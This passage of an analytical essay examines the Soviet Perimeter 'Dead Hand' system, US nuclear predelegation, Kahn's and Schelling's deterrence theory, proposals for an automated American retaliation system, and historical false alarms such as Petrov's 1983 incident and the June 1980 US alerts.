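With no backup (*g* = 0), the leader should launch if he is more than 67 per cent sure that the attack is real. With a backup that he expects to work nine times in ten (*g* = 0.9), he should launch only if he is more than 95 per cent sure. If he thinks an alarm is 80 per cent likely to be real and he has no backup, he loses an average of 20 by launching and 40 by waiting, so he launches. With the backup, he loses an average of only 4 by waiting, so he waits.

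Zheleznyakov's "hotheads" would presumably care much more about revenge than the leader above. The table compares that leader with one who considers lost retaliation ten times as bad as a mistaken launch.

| Chance that the system retaliates (*g*) | Certainty needed to launch at once, *R* = 50 | Certainty needed to launch at once, *R* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 50% |
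| 0.99 | 99.5% | 91% |

Without a backup, the vengeful leader would launch on an alarm that was probably false. A fairly reliable backup changes his decision more than the cautious leader's, but it has to be almost perfect before he becomes as patient as the other.

Because the people whose behaviour has to change are in Moscow, the system can restrain them even if nobody in Washington has heard of it.

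The leaders do have to know about Perimeter and trust it, however, because the *g* in the formula is their own estimate, not the engineers'. If Surikov was right that Soviet leaders had little faith in their ability to retaliate, Perimeter did little to calm them.

The bunker crew's freedom to refuse also gives a nervous leader a reason not to rely on the system. Yarynich stressed that the crew "can" launch, not that they must, and when Thompson asked what he would do in their place, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." If a leader thought the crew was as likely to refuse as to obey, *g* would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and the certainty he needed before launching at once would fall from 95 to 78 per cent.

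The claim that Perimeter's purpose was self-deterrence rests on what insiders said long afterwards. Thompson interviewed Yarynich in 2009, 24 years after the system entered service. Yarynich had helped to build it, took pride in it and wanted people to see it as a safeguard. In Thompson's article, neither Yarynich nor Zheleznyakov names a leader who waited, or said he would wait, because of Perimeter. Korobushin had described a different purpose to the Americans in 1992, when he said the system would have made their plans to target the Soviet leadership futile.

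The Pershing II missiles, to which Thompson linked the argument, cannot be why the Soviet Union began building Perimeter. The United States deployed them in West Germany from December 1983, almost a decade after work on the command missile had begun. They may have made Perimeter more valuable as a way to gain time, because Soviet planners expected them to leave only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. Kataev remembered them as extremely destabilising, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles and so seemed to have no target except the leaders in Moscow.

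The design of the wider command system does fit the argument. Podvig wrote in a 2019 post on *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, commenting on Khromov's notes, that waiting for reliable confirmation took much of the pressure off the leadership, and that the system could probably have absorbed an accidental launch of a few missiles without retaliating. But this effect doesn't show that anyone chose the design for that reason, and it comes from the whole system, of which the command missiles are only one part.

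The arrangement also restrained leaders more directly. When a reader asked whether a Soviet leader could have skipped the preliminary command and ordered an immediate launch, Podvig replied that, as he understood it, no such shortcut existed. A hothead would have had to go through the full procedure with other people, whether or not he trusted the backup.

If Yarynich and Zheleznyakov were right that Perimeter was meant for self-deterrence, it could serve that purpose in secret, but this does not explain why it was kept secret. Soviet leaders would have been just as patient if the Americans had also known about it, and the Americans might have been deterred as well. Yarynich himself thought so by 2009. He told Thompson that it was "nonsense not to talk about Perimeter" and suggested that publicity might deter future enemies. The most likely explanation for the secrecy is that the Soviet military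 hid things by habit and had some good reasons to hide the details of Perimeter.

### What the United States disclosed and what it hid

Thompson contrasts Soviet secrecy with the American airborne command post, Looking Glass. From 1961 to 1990 the United States always had an aircraft in the air whose crew could send a launch order to missile silos if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground. It told the Soviet Union about this, and Thompson thinks the effect was stabilising.

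When Hines asked why Soviet officers had feared an American attack in the early 1980s, however, Korobushin listed the deployment of flying command centres among the reasons, alongside more Minuteman missiles and missiles with several warheads each. He also believed that the aircraft used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands. A state needs a command post that can survive a nuclear war whether it means to start the war or to retaliate, so a suspicious opponent cannot easily tell which it intends. Disclosure may have made American retaliation more credible to Korobushin without making him feel safer.

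American presidents were much less open about who could order a launch. Predelegation means giving military commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that in late 1956 President Eisenhower authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In late 1959, he approved instructions for the commanders of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of Strategic Air Command, the air force's nuclear strike force. The instructions covered emergencies such as a Soviet attack on Washington that killed the president.

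The conditions were similar to Perimeter's. The order to the head of Strategic Air Command, which the State Department has published in censored form as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, covers a situation in which a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred" and he cannot reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. He had to confirm the attack through procedures the president had approved. The authority ended once a commander could reach the president or a successor.

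In other ways the American instructions were broader. Burr (2001) points out in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* that they hardly distinguished between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If Soviet-led forces had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

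Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, still expected allied governments to find out, and feared that they would then try to restrict the use of American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. The existence of the instructions did not become public until the early 1980s, and Burr published the text, with parts still missing, in 2001.

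So the United States also gave up a deterrent benefit to keep its instructions secret. A Soviet planner who knew about them would have had less reason to think killing the president would prevent retaliation. This weakens any explanation of Perimeter that depends on a peculiarly Soviet love of secrecy. Dulles's worry also suggests that governments may hide such arrangements from allies and their own citizens as much as from the enemy, a motive missing from Thompson's list. There is no direct evidence that Soviet leaders reasoned this way.

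Citizens and allies would have had plenty to object to. In January 1961 President Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a commander facing a large Russian attack might start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Two years later Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack. He thought that only the president should decide how to answer an apparent attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended updated instructions that were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's, and President Johnson approved them.

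Blair's research indicates that predelegation continued until at least the late 1980s. When the first documents came out in 1998, the White House declined to comment on the practice, but other sources told the *Los Angeles Times* that some elements of it still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

### Russian officials on the "Dead Hand"

Russian officials began to speak publicly about Perimeter long after Blair revealed it. Karakayev's 2011 confirmation, which Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* quotes from the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, was a fairly sober account of a backup radio link. In December 2019 Alexei Krivoruchko, a deputy defence minister, mentioned the new Sirena-M command missile in an interview with the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*, and in 2020 President Putin spoke about building a protected command centre for the strategic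 nuclear forces.

In an interview quoted in Warrior Maven's *This might be Russia's scariest doomsday weapon*, Viktor Yesin, a retired general of Russia's missile forces, said that Perimeter was working and "has even been improved". But he added that by the time the system activated, Russia would have few missiles left to launch, because it could fire only those that had survived the first attack.

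Russia may also be using less direct methods. In its account of the investigation into the bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen, the Ukrainian news site Telegraf (2026) reports that Russia probably let some information leak so that Western intelligence agencies would notice the construction. Reporters were able to find purchase records, which could be the result of a deliberate leak or of carelessness. Either way, a large bunker visible from space makes it more believable that some Russian command post would survive an attack.

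The best-known public reference to Perimeter came from Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who was then deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. In July 2025 President Trump gave Russia ten days to end its war in Ukraine. Medvedev criticised the ultimatum, and Trump called him a "failed former President" and told him to watch his words, according to Meduza's *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric* (2025). On 31 July Medvedev replied on Telegram that Trump should remember "how dangerous the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be", in the German broadcaster DW's translation (2025).

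Medvedev seems to have used the system's name as a general reminder that Russia is dangerous, since a system for retaliating after a nuclear attack had little to do with an American ultimatum about Ukraine. This was very different from the notification Belyakov had wanted. Medvedev did not claim that anyone had switched the system on or say what would make it launch.

Trump responded the next day by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words, according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). The Moscow Times (2025) noted that he did not say whether he meant nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered submarines, or which of Medvedev's remarks had prompted the order. The United States keeps nuclear-armed submarines on patrol at all times, so the order may have changed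 little at sea.

The Kremlin then played the matter down. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, urged caution about nuclear rhetoric and said that Putin's position was the definitive one, implying that Medvedev's was not. In *US nuclear signalling towards Russia* (2025), Jyri Lavikainen of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs called the American response surprisingly strong and thought it useful for deterring nuclear coercion. Medvedev claimed to be unimpressed, saying of the two submarines in February 2026 that "we still haven't found them", according to TASS's *Russia 'has not found' any submarines Trump said he would deploy*.

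## Kahn's doomsday machine and Schelling's case for giving up control

In 2009 Thompson called Perimeter a "doomsday machine", a name that the American strategist Herman Kahn had given to something much more destructive. Kahn worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, and described three imaginary machines in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. *Air Force Magazine* reprinted the descriptions as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn called the machines "almost caricaturized" and used them to clarify the strategic thinking of his time, much of which assumed that any nuclear war would be total.

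### Three imaginary machines

Kahn asked his readers to assume that $10 billion would buy a Doomsday Machine, a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its owner might bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that received signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would be killing himself and his own population.

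This machine was meant to deter a direct attack on the United States. Kahn's second invention, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, would also deter lesser provocations. The United States would write a criminal code listing in detail everything the Soviet Union was not allowed to do. It would give the machine's computer enough information about world affairs to detect any violation, and the machine would respond to one by destroying the world.

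Kahn pointed out that the Soviet Union would rush to build a machine too, and each side would race to publish its code first. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a Doomsday Machine. The computer would also have a much harder task than counting explosions, which sensors can do. To decide whether a government had secretly supported a rebellion, it would have to interpret evidence that might be incomplete or forged.

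The Homicide Pact Machine would limit the destruction to the two enemies. If one attacked the other, each would automatically destroy the other. Kahn thought it had many of the doomsday machine's drawbacks in a less extreme form. Its main advantage was that nobody would be killed by his own country's equipment. Kahn remarked that practical men preferred to be killed by the other side, even if intellectuals saw no difference. He considered the idea dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

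### What Kahn wanted from a deterrent

Kahn judged deterrents by six qualities, listed in *Herman Kahn*, a selection from his writings (Wohlstetter, 2010). A deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. "Inexorable" means that an attacker can do nothing to prevent the punishment, and "persuasive" means that the attacker believes it will come.

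The Doomsday Machine does well on most of this list. Nothing could be more frightening, and an enemy could not stop it by killing the president or destroying American missiles. Its rule is simple enough for anyone to understand. At Kahn's assumed price, it would have cost about ten weeks of American defence spending, which Schelling put at $50 billion a year in 1966. The risk of accidents is harder to judge. A machine that only counts explosions has fewer ways to go wrong than a large force of bombers and missiles, but Kahn named coding errors as an important exception to his praise.

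Kahn rejected the machine because it could not be controlled at all. He granted that it gave deterrence the best chance of working, but said that one must also consider what happens if deterrence fails. The machine would then kill too many people, and no one could intervene.

Suppose an ordinary nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity. The machine would kill ten times as many people, so it would have to reduce the yearly chance of disaster by roughly nine-tenths or more to save any lives on average. The remaining chance includes false triggers as well as real attacks. This calculation understates the machine's harm because it leaves out everyone who might have been born later.

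Kahn considered removing the computer and letting political leaders decide whether to set off the device. He still found it unacceptable, because a few people would then hold the power of life and death over the whole world. He doubted that NATO or the United States would spend billions of dollars to give them that power. He thought most decision-makers would rather risk a surprise attack, or make concessions to the point of surrender, than buy a Doomsday Machine.

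People's views on accidents seemed to support the same conclusion. According to Wohlstetter, Kahn reported that most people preferred a system that was safe from accidents but that a clever attack could defeat to one that no enemy could destroy but that carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war.

Many people nevertheless came to believe that Kahn had recommended the machine. In the mid-1960s a reviewer in The New York Review of Books summed up his public image as "Our Lord of the Doomsday Machine". The confusion is understandable. Daniel Ellsberg, Kahn's former colleague, wrote in an extract published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that Kubrick had borrowed the machine for *Dr. Strangelove* after discussing it with Kahn. Ellsberg also recalled Kahn claiming he could design such a device and that it could be ready within ten years.

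But Kahn said only that someone could build the machine, without recommending it. He wrote that he had once been wary of discussing it, in case "some colonel" issued a formal requirement for one, and that he was surprised by how unanimously people rejected it. His critics had better grounds for objecting to his main subject, how countries might fight and survive a nuclear war.

Kahn expected neither superpower to build the machine, mainly because both had too much to lose. He was less confident about other countries. He thought some might become rich and technically skilled while remaining desperate or ambitious enough to risk everything.

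### How losing control can help

Kahn wanted the owner of a deterrent to stay in control of it. Schelling pointed out that control can also be a weakness, because someone who can give way can be pressured into doing so. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he gave several examples. A time lock on a bank vault protects the staff because they cannot open the vault even at gunpoint. A secret ballot protects voters because they cannot prove how they voted, so nobody can tell whether a threat has worked. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Pirates have less reason to threaten people who dare not pay, though the law seems cruel to their victims.

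As with the house buyer's bet, the other side must be able to see the commitment. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and locks, so that robbers would have no reason to threaten him.

It must also be hard to undo, as when an army burns the bridge behind it and has to stand and fight. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling compared this with what Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Nationalist China, did when he moved a large part of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Communist mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult, so they would have had to fight if attacked. Schelling thought the United States would probably have had to help them.

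Finally, a bargainer has to commit before his opponent does. If two cars are about to collide and one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, the other has to give way, provided he sees this and still has time. Schelling borrowed the legal term "last clear chance" for the last opportunity to prevent an accident. A bargainer wants to leave that chance to his opponent. If the opponent has already given it up, committing as well makes the crash certain.

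Governments find this harder than drivers do. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". His colleagues around the table repeated "automatically". The French general Pierre Gallois admired the performance, and some French commentators proposed legal arrangements that would put France's nuclear force beyond civilian control.

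Schelling did not want the United States to depend on such displays, but he noticed that President Kennedy made a similar one during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy said the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at any country in the western hemisphere as a Soviet attack and respond with full retaliation. This threat seemed to contradict Kennedy's own policy of proportionate response, but Schelling still thought it must have somewhat raised the chance that a single explosion would start an all-out war.

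He accepted the logic behind a machine that leaves its owner no choice. Making an enormous threat would not be crazy if Soviet leaders were sure that the United States would have to carry it out, and if they had full control of their own actions, because nobody would ever have to suffer the result. He thought it would be difficult to make Soviet leaders believe the threat, because they would expect Americans to reconsider and find a way to offer what his children called "one more chance".

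Kahn's machine would remove the doubt about whether retaliation would follow an attack, but it would also turn any error into a catastrophe. Schelling's argument assumes that both sides understand the threat and can control themselves, but in a crisis they may not.

### Threatening a risk

Schelling proposed that a country could make a huge threat smaller by creating some risk of disaster that it did not fully control, rather than threatening certain disaster. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

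Giving up control differs from saying "I may retaliate". If the speaker will decide later, his opponent can guess that he will decide not to retaliate. Schelling used the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, it may tip over even if he doesn't intend it to, so the other has a good reason to row.

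In an international crisis, the chance comes from false alarms, misunderstood orders, reckless allies and officials who have to decide quickly with poor information. Schelling thought this explained how a small Western force in Europe could deter a much larger Soviet one. Even if the small force would probably lose, fighting it would risk a wider war that neither government could be sure of preventing. He therefore described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper, where a person may slip without deciding to jump, and brinkmanship as stepping onto that slope while tied to one's opponent.

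### A brinkmanship example

Suppose one country demands something worth 10 to another. In a disaster, the target would lose 100 and the threatening country 90. If the target yields, it loses 10. If it refuses and the probability of disaster is *r*, it loses 100*r* on average, so it should yield once *r* is above 10 per cent. A 12 per cent risk is therefore enough to make yielding the better choice, since refusing would mean an average loss of 12.

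Under a threat of certain disaster, the target would lose 100 by refusing, but a loss of 12 was already enough to make it yield. The extra punishment would only add danger if something went wrong, for example if the target didn't receive the message or cared about its stake much more than the other side supposed.

If the target refuses, the threatening country loses an average of 0.12 × 90 = 10.8, instead of 90. Suppose also that success is worth 10 to it, and that the target will refuse with probability *d* whatever the threat. The threat is then worth making if 10(1 − *d*) is greater than *d* times the loss from refusal.

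| | Certain disaster | 12% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Target's average loss if it refuses | 100 | 12 |
| Target's loss if it yields | 10 | 10 |
| Threatening country's average loss if the target refuses | 90 | 10.8 |
| Highest chance of refusal at which the threat is worth making | 10% | 48% |

A threat of limited risk is also easier to believe. Once the target has refused, the threatening country gains nothing directly by going ahead, so it needs another reason, such as its reputation. A reputation worth 15 would justify a 12 per cent risk of disaster but not certain disaster.

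Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that might start a total war on any given day. Its owner sets it going, cannot stop it, and tells the enemy that it will run until he complies. If the daily risk is 1 per cent and the enemy takes three days to comply, the total risk is about 3 per cent and the owner's expected loss is 2.7. If the enemy holds out, the total risk passes 12 per cent on the thirteenth day. A box certain to explode on the first day would be useless, because the enemy would have no time to comply. So if a compellent threat has to begin before anyone will believe it, it can work only if the risk is limited.

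Schelling also thought an automatic box might be safer than one its owner could switch off. An enemy who knows the owner can stop the box may hold out in the hope that the owner will lose his nerve, and the risk grows while they wait.

No real government can set the risk of war at 12 per cent, however. The target may refuse because it thinks the risk is only 5 per cent when it is actually 30 per cent, which would mean an average loss of 27 for the threatening country. The risk also accumulates with repeated use. Even if the target complies within three days every time, using the roulette box in five crises carries a 14 per cent chance of disaster.

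It is hard to tell how close a crisis came to war if it ended peacefully. Schelling believed that sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 had succeeded because it was risky, but he presented this as his opinion, and nobody can measure the risk afterwards. He himself wrote that surviving one turn at Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

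Two sides may also stumble into war when neither has threatened the other. Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, or because he thinks the other fears the same of him. Schelling called the same problem between countries the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

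To study it, Schelling gave each side a payoff of 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. Peace is the best outcome for both, so neither side would attack if it were sure the other would not. He then added a probability *P* that a side will attack even though it should not, perhaps by accident or because its leader is irrational.

A side that attacks deliberately gets 0.5 if it catches the other at peace. The probability of that is 1 − *P*, so attacking is worth 0.5(1 − *P*). If both mean to hold back, each gets (1 − *P*)² on average, because the chances of attacking and being attacked by mistake cancel out. Holding back is therefore worth more than attacking when *P* is below 50 per cent, and less when it is above. With *P* at 20 per cent, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4. With *P* at 80 per cent, holding back is worth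 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both sides attack.

Schelling found that in this version of the game, a small danger does not grow steadily larger through each side's fear increasing the other's. Below the threshold, both sides take the risk of a mistake into account and still hold back, but above it they go to war even though both prefer peace.

Automatic retaliation affects both the threshold and the probability of a mistake. Suppose both sides have a system that removes the gain from surprise, so that an attacker gets 0 instead of 0.5. Holding back is then better than attacking until *P* reaches two-thirds. But false triggers would also increase *P*, since the other side would experience them as attacks. Whether automation helps depends on which change is larger. The percentages come from Schelling's illustrative payoffs and are not estimates of how likely a real war is.

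The effect also depends on what triggers the system. A machine that launches on warning can start a war over a radar fault, and it makes its owner look ready to shoot at any moment. Wohlstetter quotes Kahn's advice against a force that looks "trigger-happy". Kahn wrote that almost all experts agreed Soviet leaders might strike if they thought the United States was about to. Self-deterrence can also calm the other side, because an enemy who knows a country can safely wait has less reason to hurry.

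Perimeter was safer than a machine that launches on warning, because it waited for nuclear explosions. But it could reassure only an enemy who knew about it, and the Soviet Union kept it secret. An American planner who had never heard of Perimeter would have thought that Soviet leaders risked losing their ability to retaliate in a decapitation strike, and might have feared that they would strike first for that reason.

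### Perimeter on Kahn's list

Judged by Kahn's six qualities, Perimeter had little in common with his doomsday machine, though it acquired the name. The ratings below are rough judgements and apply to Perimeter in crew-operated mode.

| Quality | Doomsday Machine | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Very strong | Fairly strong |
| Inexorable | Very strong | Fairly strong |
| Persuasive | Strong if announced | Absent while secret |
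| Cheap | Strong | Probably strong |
| Not accident-prone | Uncertain | Fairly strong |
| Controllable | Very weak | Fairly strong until launch |

Perimeter launches existing missiles and adds no destructive power of its own, so its deterrent effect depends on how many missiles survive the first strike. Yesin thought few would survive, but even a few could destroy several cities.

Retaliation is not inexorable, because the crew could refuse to launch. If the equipment always worked but the officers were as likely to refuse as to obey, the probability of retaliation in the earlier decapitation example would be about 53 per cent. Any probability above 9 per cent would deter an attacker who did not fear being struck first. Yarynich's uncertainty about whether he would have pressed the button therefore mattered less for deterring Washington than for reassuring a leader in Moscow. The threat of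 retaliation also resembles Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", because dead leaders cannot control what the crew does.

Perimeter's worst failing was that it persuaded nobody while it was secret. Blair's article and Karakayev's later confirmation made it more believable that a backup existed, but outsiders were still unsure how it would be used.

Perimeter's cost is not public, but its designers saved money by putting a transmitter on an existing missile. The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen must have been expensive, though it would be useful as a command post even without Perimeter.

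Perimeter is less prone to accidents because it is normally off and needs several signals before the crew can act. This protection is weakest in a crisis, when leaders are most likely to switch the system on. Schelling expected the risk of inadvertent war to rise at such times, since both sides would be on alert and ready to react quickly.

The leaders and the crew can each prevent a launch, but no one can stop the missiles once they have received the order. Kahn's objection to giving a few people power over the whole world also applies, on a smaller scale, to three duty officers in a bunker.

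In automatic mode, Perimeter would be closer to the Soviet half of a Homicide Pact Machine than to the Doomsday Machine. Removing the crew would add unnecessary certainty in quiet times, because a 53 per cent chance of retaliation is already far above the 9 per cent needed. The added certainty could matter in a crisis, because in the earlier example an attacker that feared being struck first was deterred only if retaliation was more than 55 per cent likely. But a false trigger would also be most likely in a crisis. The Soviet Union could have improved Perimeter's worst score by announcing the system, without removing the crew.

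## The proposal for an American dead hand and the record of false alarms

Perimeter suited leaders who had time to wait for the first explosions. The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed an automatic system for leaders without that time. They argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, that new weapons could strike before a president had time to respond. A computer might therefore have to detect the attack, pick a response the president had approved beforehand, and order the launch.

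### The case for deciding in advance

A Soviet bomber of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at about five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. They also worried about stealthy cruise missiles, which fly low and take roundabout routes to avoid radar. An enemy might fire these first, at the communications a president would need to order retaliation.

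About five years later, Lowther and McGiffin made a better argument in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A president might have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning, compare his options and decide, while also trying to reach a bunker or an aircraft. He would be doing this for the first time, because presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises. Lowther and McGiffin would rather he decided in peacetime, with advisers present and no missiles in the air. A president under attack might make a frightened guess, so comparing a fixed response with careful deliberation may make it look more reckless than it is.

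In their design, a newly elected president would choose a response to each of a range of possible attacks. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster than today's equipment and show him the option closest to his earlier choice, but he would still decide. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary he had done so. Belyakov had suggested much the same to the Soviet leadership in 1985.

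The authors proposed giving each task, such as deciding whether a heat signature comes from a missile, to several algorithms of different designs rather than putting a general AI in charge. The algorithms would all have to agree before the system passed the result on, and any disagreement would bring in a person.

The American system would act on its own assessment of weapons still in flight, whereas Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions. The American system would be faster, but it would act without the most reliable evidence of an attack, which is the explosions themselves.

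Lowther and McGiffin had considered other options. The United States could move its missiles onto roads and railways so that more of them survived a surprise attack. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, or place its own fast weapons near its adversaries to push them into arms control talks. They saw drawbacks in all of these, and in AI too. A program can learn Go by playing it repeatedly, but there is no series of nuclear wars to train it on. They wrote that their main concern was the shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the country chose.

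### Is there really less time?

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, a reply on the same website, disputed the premise. He pointed out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives the president more warning, although its target is harder to predict. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but cannot reach a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been one for decades.

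He also listed cheaper remedies, including mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. The United States always has missile submarines at sea, and it could give their captains sealed orders to open if the government had been destroyed. This is the most damaging reply, because the proposal treats ensuring retaliation and retaliating quickly as the same problem. If submarines will survive the attack, a president who has six minutes to live does not have to retaliate within six minutes, as long as someone can send or open an order afterwards. Speed matters mainly for missiles in silos and bombers on runways, which the attack might destroy.

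O'Brien also objected that the system's data could be unreliable. An enemy can feed false information to sensors before a crisis, and a conventional war may destroy the satellites and communications links that the system relies on. Go players can always see where the stones are, whereas an automatic system would have to interpret missing and forged information. Treating lost data as a sign of attack would be dangerous, but a system that ignored such losses might fail to respond to the attack it was built for.

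The rule that algorithms must agree has a similar problem. It works well against ordinary missiles, because radars can confirm what satellites have detected. But the second check takes time, and the proposal is based on the claim that there is none. A stealthy cruise missile might never appear on radar. The algorithms would then disagree, and the system would return the decision to the president, who would have six minutes to make it.

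O'Brien did want computers to help analysts. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, at a nuclear storage site in the Arctic and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. During the crisis, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island. Software that connected the pictures in time could have helped prevent a disastrous decision while leaving the decision to people.

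### Petrov and the alarm of September 1983

How much a person adds to such a system depends partly on how reliable its warnings are, and warning systems have often been wrong. In the best-known case, on the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later they reported several more, which led the computer to signal a "missile attack". Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, judged the alarm false.

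In the Arms Control Association's account, Petrov later said he had broken protocol by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow, because nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Many people credit him with preventing a nuclear war.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, accepts that Petrov made the right judgement but doubts that it averted a war. The alarm apparently went up the chain of command to the General Staff automatically. Petrov's contribution was to report that he thought it was false. His crew had found no fault in the equipment or software, but the satellite image did not show a launch. He also knew that the satellite system had been in service for less than a year and that false alarms were common. Investigators later concluded that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

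The command centres of the early-warning army, the air defence forces and the General Staff were above Petrov in the chain of command. Podvig has found no evidence that any of them was about to accept the alarm as real. Even if they had, they would at most have issued the preliminary command, which unlocks a launch order without sending one. The leadership would then have waited for explosions before ordering a launch, and there would have been none.

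Petrov corrected the machine, but he was probably not the only safeguard against war. Under the sequence Soviet planners had designed, other people could also have caught the error, and if they had missed it, the absence of any explosion could still have revealed it. A system that launched on satellite data alone would have removed those later checks. Lowther and McGiffin's system might still have avoided a launch, because radar would not have confirmed the missiles.

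### The order that one division obeyed

In the mid-1970s, according to Yarynich's book, a technical fault sent an automatic order for combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Only one missile division obeyed it.

Yarynich called this order a "preliminary command", and Podvig has sometimes repeated the name. But in his 2025 paper Podvig explains that Yarynich used the term differently. The order only raised the forces' alert level and did not unlock the transmission of a launch order, so even a system in automatic mode would have had no permission to launch.

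People at about 29 command centres stopped the error, and people at one let it through. The result depended on many officers who could judge the order separately. If the same program had run at every command centre, it would probably have given the same answer everywhere, right or wrong.

Officers also caused some of the false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar station in the Soviet Far East was showing a senior party official how the system worked. He ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and the General Staff received an alarm about a missile attack from China. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed missiles were due to land. In the United States, a training exercise showing a massive Soviet strike appeared on the live system on 9 November 1979. Crews in the Minuteman launch centres received a preliminary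 warning, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

### Two hundred missiles, then none

The American false alarms of June 1980 are harder to reconcile with trust in human judgement. Podvig reconstructed them from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD, the command that collected data from every warning sensor, reported that none had detected anything. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Another display, at the Pentagon, showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

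Everyone was soon convinced that the data were wrong. But ten minutes after calling a conference, the Pentagon duty officer raised it to a more serious level, which brought in senior commanders. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading.

Three days later the error came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the others had agreed there was no attack.

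Investigators blamed a computer chip worth less than 50 cents for inserting the digit 2 into a message sent continually to show that the line was working. The message normally reported zero incoming missiles. But Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

People eventually ended the alarm, and the steps they had taken were reversible. But the officers at Strategic Air Command acted on a screen full of random numbers even though they had direct data from satellites and some radars showing no attack. Podvig blames their procedures, which were written on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. The checklist had no instructions for dealing with a machine that nobody trusted. He suspects that officers would find it even harder to dismiss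 a persuasive assessment written by an AI system, especially if the people they telephoned for advice did not know how the system had produced it.

Soviet operators knew their equipment was unreliable, which was an odd advantage because it gave them reason to doubt an alarm. Better equipment would produce fewer false alarms, but officers might believe more of them.

### A minute to decide

People did not stop the error when an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq on the night of 22 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they launched the missile themselves. This is worse for the idea of human control than the failure to override that Hammond and colleagues reported.

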